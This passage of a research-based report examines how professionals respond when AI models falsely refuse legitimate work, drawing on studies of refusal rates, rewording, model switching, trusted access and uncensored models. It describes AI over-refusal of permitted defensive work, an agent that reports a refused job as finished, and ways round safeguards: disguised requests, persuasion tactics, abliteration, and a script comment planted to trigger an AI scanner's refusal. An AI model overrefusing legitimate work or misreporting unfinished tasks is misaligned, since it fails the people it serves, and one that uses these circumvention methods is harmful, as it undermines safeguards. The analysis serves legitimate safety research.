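# How Professionals Respond to Repeated AI Refusals: Workarounds, Model Switching and the Safety Value of Refusing

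## What can a professional do after an AI model refuses?

A refusal occurs when an AI model or its surrounding safeguards decline all or part of a request on safety or policy grounds. Developers build in refusals to keep their products from helping people write ransomware or make biological weapons. The same request can also come from someone whose job is to prevent these harms, and declining a request made for a legitimate purpose is a false refusal. Incident responders, investigators and military analysts can all encounter false refusals in their work. How they respond helps show how much refusals improve safety, because an attacker who sends the same request has many of the same options.

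Suppose a malware analyst asks an AI model to explain the code of a suspicious program found on an employee's laptop, because the company needs to know which servers it contacts and what it changes, and the model refuses. Such requests are routine. An analyst at G DATA (2026), a German antivirus company, settled on Anthropic's Claude models for taking malware apart and had them write out every step a person would need to check the result. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

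### Where the refusal comes from

The refusal may come from the model itself. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and this tendency is stored in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model has it. This kind of refusal looks like any other reply, with a few sentences explaining that the model will not help.

A refusal may also come from a safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that watch an exchange for potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks. When a classifier flags such a request to a Claude Fable model, the company's most capable general release, the Claude app runs the request again on an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models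 in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the user sees a notice of the switch and that the conversation stays on the older model until the user changes it back. Software developers who use the model through its programming interface get a different signal, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells them to look for a code that marks the response as a refusal. Refusals written by the model itself do not carry this code.

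The analyst's request should have gone through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories for its Fable 5 classifiers, from prohibited to benign. It classes malware reverse engineering as benign, and writing, modifying or debugging malware as prohibited. But an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, warned that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

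One reason harmless requests get refused is that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Another reason is that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploads, so a harmless question can trigger them if the attached file contains material they are meant to detect. Attackers have tried to exploit this sensitivity. The security company ESET found a malicious script, used against a target in Ukraine, with an added comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. The comment had no effect on how the script ran and was meant to make an AI scanner refuse before it reached the harmful code.

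Refusals can come from safeguards that screen requests or from the model itself, so removing one source can leave the other in place. In one tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders, the company removes the safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The model still declines some requests, such as testing the defences of a system in live use, so OpenAI trained another version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

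### The possible responses

The analyst can stop using AI for the task, change the request, or change the tool. The table lists stopping first, then the other options from the smallest change to the largest, and shows how each option affects each source of refusal.

| Response | Refusals trained into the model | Safeguard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Give up, or work by hand | No model involved | No model involved |
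| Reword the request | Still there | Still there |
| State credentials | Still there | Still there |
| Disguise the request | Still there | Still there |
| Try another hosted model | Those of the new model | That of the new service, if any |
| Apply for trusted access | Some may remain | Relaxed or removed |
| Run an ordinary open-weight model | Still there | None, unless the user adds one |
| Run an uncensored model | Mostly gone | None, unless the user adds one |
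| Adopt a domain-specific model | Depends on the builder | Depends on the builder |

Working by hand means opening the file in the tools analysts used before AI models existed. This takes more time, which the analyst may not have during a break-in.

A workaround is a change to a request meant to get the same model to answer after a refusal. Rewording, stating credentials and disguising the request are all workarounds. Someone who rewords a request keeps its true purpose but changes the language, for example by asking what a function does instead of how the program steals passwords. This is honest, and Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and try again. It also tells developers that sending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal. But if the file triggered the classifier, rewording the question does not remove the trigger.

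Stating credentials means adding a true account of one's role or authority, such as a sentence explaining that the analyst works in incident response and has permission to examine the file. A disguised request has a false purpose or setting, such as an invented story or a jailbreak prompt (text written to defeat a model's safeguards). The difference is whether the statement is true, and a model often cannot tell from the text alone because an honest analyst and a criminal posing as one can type the same sentence.

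Besides trying workarounds, the analyst can take the task to another hosted model, one that runs on a company's servers. That model will refuse different requests, but not necessarily fewer. Choosing a less capable Claude model in advance does not avoid the screening, since Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as well. Switching to another company's model may not help either. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described rerouting suspect requests to the older GPT-5.2 and acknowledged that the company's automated detection can mistake legitimate work for misuse.

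Trusted access is a developer's scheme that gives vetted professionals a model with fewer restrictions. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and accepts individuals as well as organisations. An individual needs a paid plan and government photo identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Although that is fast for vetting, it is slow for an analyst responding to an intrusion already under way. The programme generally requires Anthropic to retain users' data, and approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so an analyst who examines malware for clients needs a further approval. Approved users may still meet some refusals. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement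 customers, which matters for professions outside corporate security.

The analyst can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own machines, outside the developer's control. A model on the analyst's own computer runs without the developer's classifier but keeps the refusals trained into its parameters. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) notes that the major open-weight families typically ship with safety training, so an ordinary one may well refuse the analyst too. Reports often confuse these two safeguards. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik described open-source models as "lacking guardrails or restrictions", which is right about the classifier but wrong about the trained refusals.

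An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom refuses. 10a Labs uses the term "uncensoring" for techniques that act on the refusals trained into a model's parameters, not on external filters. One technique, abliteration, involves comparing the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finding the pattern that marks refusal, and changing the parameters to suppress it. Another is to train the model further on examples that contain no refusals. With either technique, the analyst has to trust whoever altered the model. Many ready-made uncensored models are available, but an ordinary open-weight model is not one of them.

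A domain-specific model is one built or adapted for a single field, such as military or forensic work. Adopting one is the response furthest removed from the original refusal because it replaces the tool for a whole category of work, while the others deal with one refused task. A domain-specific model does not necessarily refuse more or less often than a general one. This option can also overlap with others in the table. For example, professionals reach GPT-5.6-Cyber, a domain-specific model, through trusted access, while another organisation might adapt an open-weight model for its own use.

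Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that a human defender can rephrase, add context or do the work manually, whereas an automated agent may fail and report the job as finished. Developers can now prepare for refusals by naming up to three other Claude models to receive a refused request in turn, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains.

### Displacement and substitution

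Displacement is the movement of a refused task to another model, tool or method. A successful workaround is not displacement, because the original model ends up doing the work. The substitution rate is the share of refused users who find another source of help. This is a narrower measure, because someone who tries three other models without getting help has displaced the task but not found a substitute.

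Suppose models refuse 100 analysts. Forty reword the request and get an answer from the same model. Thirty-five try a different model, and 28 of them get the help they need. Fifteen do the work by hand, and ten give up. Displacement has occurred in 50 cases, counting those who tried another model and those who worked by hand, but the substitution rate is 28 per cent. If the 40 whose rewording worked are excluded, the substitution rate is 47 per cent, or 28 of 60. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which denominator was used. Automatic fallback complicates the count, because a request that passes from Fable to Opus 4.8 changes models without the user choosing to switch.

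Substitution matters for safety because it affects marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people could do with existing alternatives. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, using the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have greatly helped an attacker. The same jailbreak adds nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

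### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study follows a professional from the refusal to the finished task, so describing what people do requires several kinds, each of which misses something different.

Experiments are the best way to establish cause, because researchers who assign refusals at random can attribute differences in people's reactions to the refusals. But experiments are less realistic than ordinary use. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants from an online research platform saw 18 answers prepared in advance, of which two were refusals in one condition and four in another. They could not reword a question or reply. A design like this can measure how refusals affect opinions of an AI system, but not what professionals do after a refusal. Its refusal rates also don't estimate how often refusals happen in ordinary use, because the researchers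 chose them.

Collections of real prompts come closer to the work professionals do. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 prompts from a contest in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. A strength of the collection is that every prompt served permitted defensive work, so any refusal was a false one. However, each exchange has a single turn, so the data doesn't show what the student did next. The researchers rewrote the prompts themselves to test whether different wording would help, which doesn't show whether users would persist. They also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so a team with a stricter definition would get a lower rate from the same replies. The models date from 2024.

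Interviews and surveys can fill in what someone expected, what they tried and why they stopped. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health and interviewed 16 of them. Samples that small can show which reactions exist but give poor estimates of how common they are. Only 13 of the 32 users in the survey had met a refusal directly when seeking support. The therapists and other professionals mostly judged refusals that users had received, rather than describing refusals of their own work. People who volunteer to discuss a refusal may also remember it better than those who gave it little thought.

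Incident reports describe cases with real stakes and often name the organisation. For example, the model-hosting company Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model after leading American ones declined to analyse data from a break-in. One well-documented case is enough to prove that switching happens, but not to show how often, because there is no count of the organisations that met the same refusal and did something else. A company that switches successfully is also more likely to be reported on than an analyst who uses a disassembler instead.

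Counts of models and downloads have the opposite problem, because they are large but include almost no information about the people involved. 10a Labs counted repositories, the online folders in which people publish models, and one model can fill several of them. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, but no human checked its accuracy, and the search missed private repositories and several other channels. Download figures are an unreliable measure of use because Hugging Face counts every request to certain files as a download, and its standard figures do not remove repeat requests by the same user. An automated system that fetches a model every night can therefore register hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads it once and shares it among fifty analysts registers one. Neither number shows why someone wanted an uncensored model, which may be because another model refused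 a legitimate request, because they write explicit fiction, or because they were curious.

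## How often do refused users persist, switch or give up?

In public chat logs, most refused conversations end at the refusal, and most users who carry on try the same request again. The logs do not show how many of the users who stopped took their request to another model, and the people in them tend to be enthusiasts and testers rather than people at work. Other research records how people felt about a refusal, which can differ from what they did next.

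### What users did in the chat logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used 354,127 conversations with 15 models, from two public collections, to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance that a user sends another message. The requests that models refuse tend to come from people who leave early whatever the reply, so a simple comparison of refused and answered users overstates the effect. For one model, Koala-13b, the simple comparison showed a drop of 21 percentage points. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests, the drop was 3 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

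The adjustment is possible because language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. One request, for an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same version of GPT-4, which refused it nine times and answered it once. When requests match this closely, a difference in what users do next probably comes from the refusal.

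Kireyev divided the conversations into 19 samples, each covering one model and one group of users, and 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and the other six showed no clear effect. Part of the variation comes from the users, since refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced that likelihood by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky requests. A rate measured in one group may therefore be wrong for another, including incident responders.

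The method also fails where refusals are most predictable, because it compares refused requests with similar ones that were answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of the risky requests it received, which left too few similar answered requests for comparison. An analyst whose malware questions are always refused would leave none.

Across the study's 13 samples, users sent another message in 3,046 of 22,242 refused conversations, a rough overall persistence rate of about 14 per cent. Many of the rest would have ended anyway, because most conversations in these logs are short. Users of one GPT-4 version sent another message only 36 to 41 per cent of the time when the model had not refused.

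An AI judge then sorted the follow-up messages. Of those that were not blank, 58 per cent repeated or reworded the refused request. Another 20 per cent escalated with role-play, threats or other jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5 per cent of the messages that followed an answer. Repeats and escalations occurred in at most 11 per cent of all refused conversations, so written second attempts were uncommon in these logs.

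Some users persisted by sending blank messages, which make the model generate a new reply. In a sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41 per cent of the messages after a refusal were blank, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to provide. Only in this sample did refusals appear to increase the number of users who continued, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

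### An ended conversation is not always a user giving up

A conversation that stops at the refusal looks the same in the logs whether the user gave up, opened a new chat, asked another company's model or did the work by hand. Some users evidently did try again in a new chat. Kireyev gives the example of someone who submitted the same jailbreak prompt in two conversations in the same month, and the model refused one and answered the other. In the three largest samples, around four in five of the closely matched pairs of requests came from a single internet address. The share of users who gave up is therefore probably below the 86 per cent of conversations that ended at the refusal, by an amount Kireyev did not measure. The addresses could be used to count the people who returned to the same site, but not those who went to a different one.

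The 14 per cent is also a share of conversations, and one persistent person can account for many of them. In the largest sample, 93 per cent of conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once.

These users also had less reason to persist than most professionals do. The study kept only requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and its examples include fiction, role-play and jailbreak templates. Someone who wants a story about hypnosis can drop the idea without consequence. The malware analyst still has to find out which servers the program contacts, so professionals probably abandon a refused task less often than these users did. Professionals may also have more alternatives, such as specialist tools and colleagues. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, so they predate the safeguards on current models.

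### How people judged refusals

Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, tend to prefer answers to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of the time, and the rest lost or tied. Refusals won 16 per cent of the time when the model lacked the information or ability to answer, and 8 per cent when it refused on ethical or safety grounds. Ethical or safety refusals won only 4 per cent of the time when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

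Votes are weak evidence about switching because the voter already has the second model's answer on the screen, while a refused analyst has to find another model, check that it is safe to use with the data and learn how well it works. Pasch also left out conversations with more than one exchange, partly to exclude jailbreak attempts and clarifications, so the study cannot show how often people reworded a refused request.

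People were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when a request looked dangerous. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of the time when a moderation tool had flagged the request and 7 per cent when it had not. About 70 per cent of the ethical refusals were for requests the tool had not flagged, many of them harmless jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The votes don't show how people react when a request looks dangerous but is legitimate, as a professional's can be.

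Wording affects these judgements. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate eight answers each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The researchers assigned a motive for each request. A participant asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be a humorist compiling a book or someone looking for material to offend people. The model either answered in full or responded in one of four other ways:

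- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of help with a safer topic
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable detail

Participants reacted less than half as negatively to partial answers as to flat refusals. Their assigned motive made almost no difference, and they preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. They also rated how willing they would be to use the model again, but the study did not track whether they did.

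A partial answer, which Zheng and colleagues describe as deliberately vague or incomplete, can please the user without completing the task. For example, an analyst who needs the address of a particular server cannot use a general account of how malware communicates. A developer that replaced flat refusals with partial answers might therefore receive fewer complaints while just as many professionals sought help from other sources. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested rarely gave partial answers, so few refused users would have encountered one.

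The logs contain some evidence that a refusal's wording also affects what users do. For one GPT-4 version, Kireyev found that short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Longer refusals also received more votes in Pasch's data. Neither study assigned length at random, so longer refusals may have done better because they followed different requests or included more help.

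### Do explanations still help when refusals are frequent?

Explaining refusals may help less when they are frequent, as they may be for a professional who works with malware every day. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 participants saw zero, two or four refusals among their answers, and some were given a reason for the refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

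Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. But all the groups, including the one that saw no refusals, gave the system similar overall ratings, which covered whether they intended to use it again. However, participants had no task of their own to finish and no other system to turn to.

These results apply only partly to safety refusals. The questions were about general knowledge, and the stated reason for refusing was always too little or conflicting information. Users may resent a safety refusal more than an inability to answer, because they learn that the system could perhaps answer but will not. This is consistent with Pasch's voting data, in which ethical refusals won half as often as refusals for lack of information or ability.

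A safety refusal that gives a reason can also be more useful, because the reason may tell the user what to change. Zheng and colleagues found that people reacted less negatively to safety refusals with a reason than to flat ones, but each participant saw each type of refusal only once. Explanations could plausibly lose their effect when safety refusals become frequent, but neither experiment tested this.

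### People with similar feelings responded differently

Tang and colleagues interviewed six users about mental health support, and the three who disliked being refused each responded differently. One became very angry and sad but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend professional help. Another felt "kind of betrayed" and eventually accepted the refusal as a machine being cautious, but still felt that nobody could help. A third found ChatGPT's deflections "insulting" and moved to Google's Gemini, which gave some guidance but couldn't go as deep as this user wanted.

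All three might have given similar answers in a survey of angry users, but only the third switched. The second accepted the refusal and stopped asking but still needed help, so giving up can be hard to interpret. The third got only part of what they wanted, so whether this counts as substitution depends on how much help a researcher's definition requires.

The survey suggests that opinions of a refusal can improve with time. Respondents rated refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and the average was 3.49 for the short-term effect (minutes or hours) and 4.07 for the long-term one. The scenarios came mainly from news stories and Reddit posts, which overrepresent bad experiences. The mental health professionals gave higher ratings than the users (4.07 against 3.64), but with 21 professionals and 32 users, the gap could easily be chance. The professionals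 were also judging whether a refusal protected someone in distress, and many favoured sending the person to a human. An incident responder has no equivalent reason to welcome a refusal, because it blocks the responder's own work.

### Which rates exist for professionals?

None of the studies described above gives the share of refused professionals who reword their request, switch models, work by hand or give up, or the share of switchers who then get the help they need. For professionals, the studies measure only how often models refuse. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals of cyber defence requests, and wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic study of how refusals affect legitimate defensive work.

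Reports of organisations that switched models cannot show how common switching is without a count of all those refused. Suppose a researcher finds that 40 security teams moved to an open-weight model after a refusal in one year. If 50 teams were refused that year, 80 per cent of them switched. If 4,000 were refused, only 1 per cent switched, and the other 3,960 reworded the request, did the work by hand, used some other tool or dropped the task.

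Changes in the number of switchers can also mislead. If more teams adopt AI and the number refused grows from 4,000 to 8,000, while 1 per cent still switch, the number of switchers doubles from 40 to 80 although refused teams are no more likely to switch than before. If developers then reduce false refusals so that only 2,000 teams encounter one, and 1.5 per cent of those switch, the number falls to 30 even though refused teams have become more likely to switch.

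The researcher also has to decide whether to count teams or refusals. If a team meets 200 refusals in a year and switches after the last one, a count of teams records it as a switcher, but only one of its 200 refusals was followed by a switch. Counting teams is a better way to estimate how many customers a developer loses, while counting refusals better shows what a typical refusal leads to.

Researchers could collect the missing figures by linking each conversation to the user's own account of it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tried this with 26 college students over two weeks. The students used a browser extension to submit 206 reports, each with a link to a ChatGPT conversation, a description of how it went and a satisfaction rating. They reported that 23.1 per cent of the tasks failed, even though average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. This is not a refusal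 rate, because the failures also included factual errors and misunderstandings. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, so a long conversation can be a sign of trouble, much like the repeated attempts in Kireyev's logs.

Researchers could give a similar extension to security teams and add questions about what each person did after a refusal and whether it worked. Ojewale and colleagues released the software for other groups to adapt, although the current version accepts only ChatGPT links. The students chose which conversations to report, but a study of switching would need every refusal, including minor ones that people forget once a reworded request succeeds. Security teams would also have to remove clients' data from the transcripts before sharing them.

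## Does rewording, stating credentials or disguising a request work?

Honest rewording gets some refused requests answered, but in the most direct test, models still refused most of them. Stating credentials is less promising, because several models refuse more often when a user mentions their profession or says they have permission. A disguised request may get an answer, but the user takes on new risks, and the answer may fit the invented story better than the real task.

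Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 prompts from a student cyber defence competition. Models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent. They refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. Models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that included a statement of authorisation, for example that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6 per cent of prompts without one.

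The researchers then had a language model remove the statement of authorisation from the prompts while keeping the technical request. Refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, or from 218 to 137 per 1,000 requests. If the new wording caused no new refusals, it would get an answer for 37 per cent of the users first refused and leave the rest without one. This rewording is honest because it leaves out a true statement without adding a false one.

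### How reliable are the competition figures?

The comparison of attack vocabulary did not use matched prompts. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they formed them by searching for 11 words. A student who writes "payload" is probably doing different work from one who asks about a firewall rule, and models refused 34.3 per cent of malware analysis prompts but none of the log analysis prompts. Part of the gap between 30.5 and 11.2 per cent could therefore come from the tasks. Replacing the attack words and running the prompts again would have separated the effect of wording from that of the task, but the researchers report rewriting results only for statements of authorisation.

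Another of their analyses suggests that swapping single words would have a limited effect. They tried to predict which prompts models refused, scoring each method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on attack words and statements of authorisation together scored 0.572, while those based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. Replacing "exploit" with a synonym leaves most of that meaning unchanged.

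The groups were also small. The published percentages imply that about 120 prompts contained attack vocabulary and roughly as many stated authorisation, so the fall from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent represents about ten prompts. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 per cent for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, appears to reflect five refusals out of ten prompts.

Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary and Campbell and colleagues do not report rerunning the unchanged prompts. They describe rewriting "refused prompts". If they reran only those, the refusal rate could not have risen, because they would not have retested the prompts that models had already answered.

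The method of counting refusals probably made the rates too high. A program marked a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious", so a full and helpful analysis that called a file potentially malicious would have counted as a refusal. The program also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional. When three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand, they judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the program had marked 50 per cent. The overcount may be worst for malware analysis, where phrases like "potentially malicious" are a normal part of a good answer.

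A similar keyword search identified the statements of authorisation. Its list included "our network" and "competition", which are weak evidence that someone is claiming authority. Professionals might also word their claims differently from students in a contest, for example by naming a client or citing the terms of a contract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3. Because the rates vary so widely and all three models date from 2024, they are a poor guide to what an incident responder would meet in late 2026. The finding that a claim of authority can raise refusals has better support, because researchers studying legal requests found the same thing with a stronger design.

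### Stating a legal role

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open-weight models of the kind a law office might run on its own computers to keep case data confidential. They gave each model the same 1,000 harmless English prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening sentence stating the user's legal role. In one version the user was a defence lawyer, and in the other the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The researchers adapted the second version from prompts that such a court uses. They set the models to always output the likeliest next word, which left much less room for chance than in the competition study.

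Refusals rose clearly in three of the four models when prompts stated a professional role, and claiming to work for a supreme court generally raised them more than claiming to be a defence lawyer. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a stated role, and adding one made little difference. For the Swiss model Apertus, the supreme court claim raised refusals from 1.6 to 25 per cent in French, but only from 2 to 3.8 per cent in German.

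The researchers repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, asking the models to extract key information. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs each model refused, first without the supreme court sentence and then with it.

| Model | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 69.0 | 25.6 → 28.5 | 12.5 → 23.4 |
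| Apertus 8B | 1.4 → 3.9 | 0.8 → 2.5 | 1.1 → 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 |

A clerk using Llama in English would lose about 830 of the 1,652 paragraphs by adding one polite sentence of introduction. A clerk using Gemma on the same judgments could include the sentence or leave it out, although Gemma refused more often with a stated role on the 1,000 general prompts. No rule about stating one's profession fits all these cases, so an office would have to test its typical requests with and without the introduction on the model it plans to use. The large hosted models that many professionals use may react differently from these small ones.

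A true statement about one's role can also fail because the material itself causes the refusal. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers identified themselves as researchers and asked language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44 per cent of requests on average, most often because of the survivors' descriptions of violence. A racial slur in an interview almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker had not used it as an insult. The study did not test requests that left out the researchers' role, so it cannot show whether stating it helped or did harm. Rewording is also of limited use here, because researchers can rewrite their own question but not what a survivor said.

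### Trying again

Repeating a request sometimes works. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), an article about AI models refusing cybersecurity work, reports complaints from people in the industry that the same request could get a detailed answer, a shortened one or a complete refusal on different days. This happened even to researchers the developers had verified.

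But a user who has just been refused is more likely to be refused again than the average refusal rate suggests, because the requests that fail first are mostly ones that models tend to refuse. Suppose a model always refuses 100 of 1,000 requests, refuses another 44 half the time, and never refuses the rest. On the first attempt it refuses 122, or 12.2 per cent, which matches the average in the competition study. When those 122 users try again, it refuses 111 of them, or 91 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, only 15 of the 1,000 requests would be refused twice.

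Light rewording has a similar problem. For each prompt in the competition, Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten prompts closest to it in meaning. Models refused 32.7 per cent of the prompts closest to a refused one, and 12.3 per cent of those closest to an answered one. A lightly reworded request is therefore likely to be another of the kind that models refuse. If the user stays in the same conversation, the model also reads the earlier request and its own refusal.

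### Automated agents

An AI agent, which works through a task by calling a model many times, can try again after a refusal only if its builder has planned for it. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), a program directed AI models as they tried to break into a server. If a model refused in the first two turns, the program restated that the work was authorised and let the model continue. If it refused later, the program ended the run.

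Anthropic's servers were overloaded during part of the experiment, and the program recorded 91 of their error messages as refusals. The errors triggered this rule and cut short 39 of the 100 runs with Claude. The worst affected runs lasted about three turns on average, while successful ones lasted about 16. A real refusal would have triggered the same rule, so a defender's agent built this way would stop with the work unfinished.

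Erdem's study does not test whether restating authorisation overcomes a refusal, because no model refused. The study covered 400 runs, 100 with each of four models, against a deliberately vulnerable server that Erdem owned. No recorded refusal persisted after one restatement of authorisation, but Erdem inspected the logs and found that every recorded refusal was a server error. Erdem withdrew an earlier draft's claim that Claude had refused 42 per cent of the time. Every run also began by telling the model that it was carrying out an authorised security assessment, so the study cannot show what the models would have done without being told.

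The contrast with the competition is smaller than it appears. Erdem gave the models one task 400 times, while Campbell and colleagues used 2,390 prompts on many different tasks. If a model accepts a particular request, repeating it 100 times will produce about 100 acceptances, which shows very little about how it handles other requests. Erdem also looked for explicit refusals, whereas the competition figures include vague answers. Erdem put the statement of authorisation in the agent's setup instructions, along with the tools to use and the stages to follow, while the students put it in their questions. The two studies also used different models. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

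In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) gave agents 78 security tasks, first without and then with a sentence saying that the evaluation was authorised and defensive, and that the targets were artificial and isolated from the internet. An unaltered DeepSeek model completed 24 tasks with the sentence and 17 without it. An unaltered GLM model completed 21 with it and 23 without it. Either difference could be due to chance.

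They measured completed tasks, not refusals, and a model can fail a task for many reasons besides refusing. Another AI model checked excerpts from 650 runs by unaltered models for them and found no refusals, although the excerpts left out much of the text. Here too, the added sentence may have had few refusals to prevent. Campbell and colleagues had warned that telling a defensive agent about its authority might make it refuse more often. Neither experiment with agents supports this warning, but neither gives people who build agents much reason to expect that adding such a statement would help.

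### Disguised requests

A professional who has read these results could reasonably conclude that honesty is a poor strategy, because the true explanation may make refusal more likely and approval for trusted access can take days. Someone entitled to examine a file may also feel that inventing a setting for the request harms nobody.

Field reports show why professionals might disguise a request. In *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент*, Antipov (August 2026) reported that safety filters had begun to hamper the analysis of real attacks and that Claude had refused to read another AI agent's code. It is much harder to estimate how many professionals respond to such refusals by disguising their next request. Kireyev's chat logs contain jailbreak attempts, but most were not by people at work, and professionals who disguise requests have good reason not to tell their employer or a journalist.

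Disguising a request tends to reduce refusals. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests requests that breach research integrity norms, models refused less often as the improper purpose became less explicit.

Persuasion tactics that work on people can also change a model's answer without making the request any more legitimate. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o-mini. As GeekWire reported, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. It complied with 33 per cent of plain requests and 72 per cent of those that used a persuasion tactic.

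In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues repeated their earlier experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent over 126,000 conversations. The smaller increase suggests that newer models resist persuasion better, but the requests were also harder, since all of them concerned making regulated substances. The models were supposed to refuse these requests, so the figures do not predict how a malware analyst would fare. They do show that a model's decision can depend on features of a message that have nothing to do with whether the user should get help.

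Developers have an incentive to close these gaps, and their customers can now compare how well they do so. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, and keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. A model that gets better at resisting false stories will resist them from professionals too, so a disguise that a team uses routinely may stop working after an update, possibly in the middle of an investigation.

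Users who disguise requests also risk losing their accounts. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and a developer can suspend an account for breaking those terms. Good intentions may not help much, because a jailbreak prompt from an incident responder looks like one from a criminal. If a team shares one account, a suspension could cut off colleagues who never disguised anything. Honest requests carry much less of this risk, even when the model refuses them.

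Disguising a request may also produce a worse answer, because a model fits its reply to the situation described. Suppose an analyst presents a real break-in as a classroom exercise. The model might suggest wiping the infected computer, which is harmless in a classroom but destroys evidence in an investigation. If the analyst presents the malware as part of a novel, the model may invent a convincing server address when the analyst needs the real one. The analyst then has to work out which parts of the answer belong to the story. An expert may manage this, but a less experienced colleague who sees the answer without the prompt won't know it was written for an invented situation.

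Investigators may also later have to explain to a client or a court how they reached a conclusion, and a transcript that begins with a false story makes the rest of their work look less trustworthy.

### Why a claimed profession can count against the speaker

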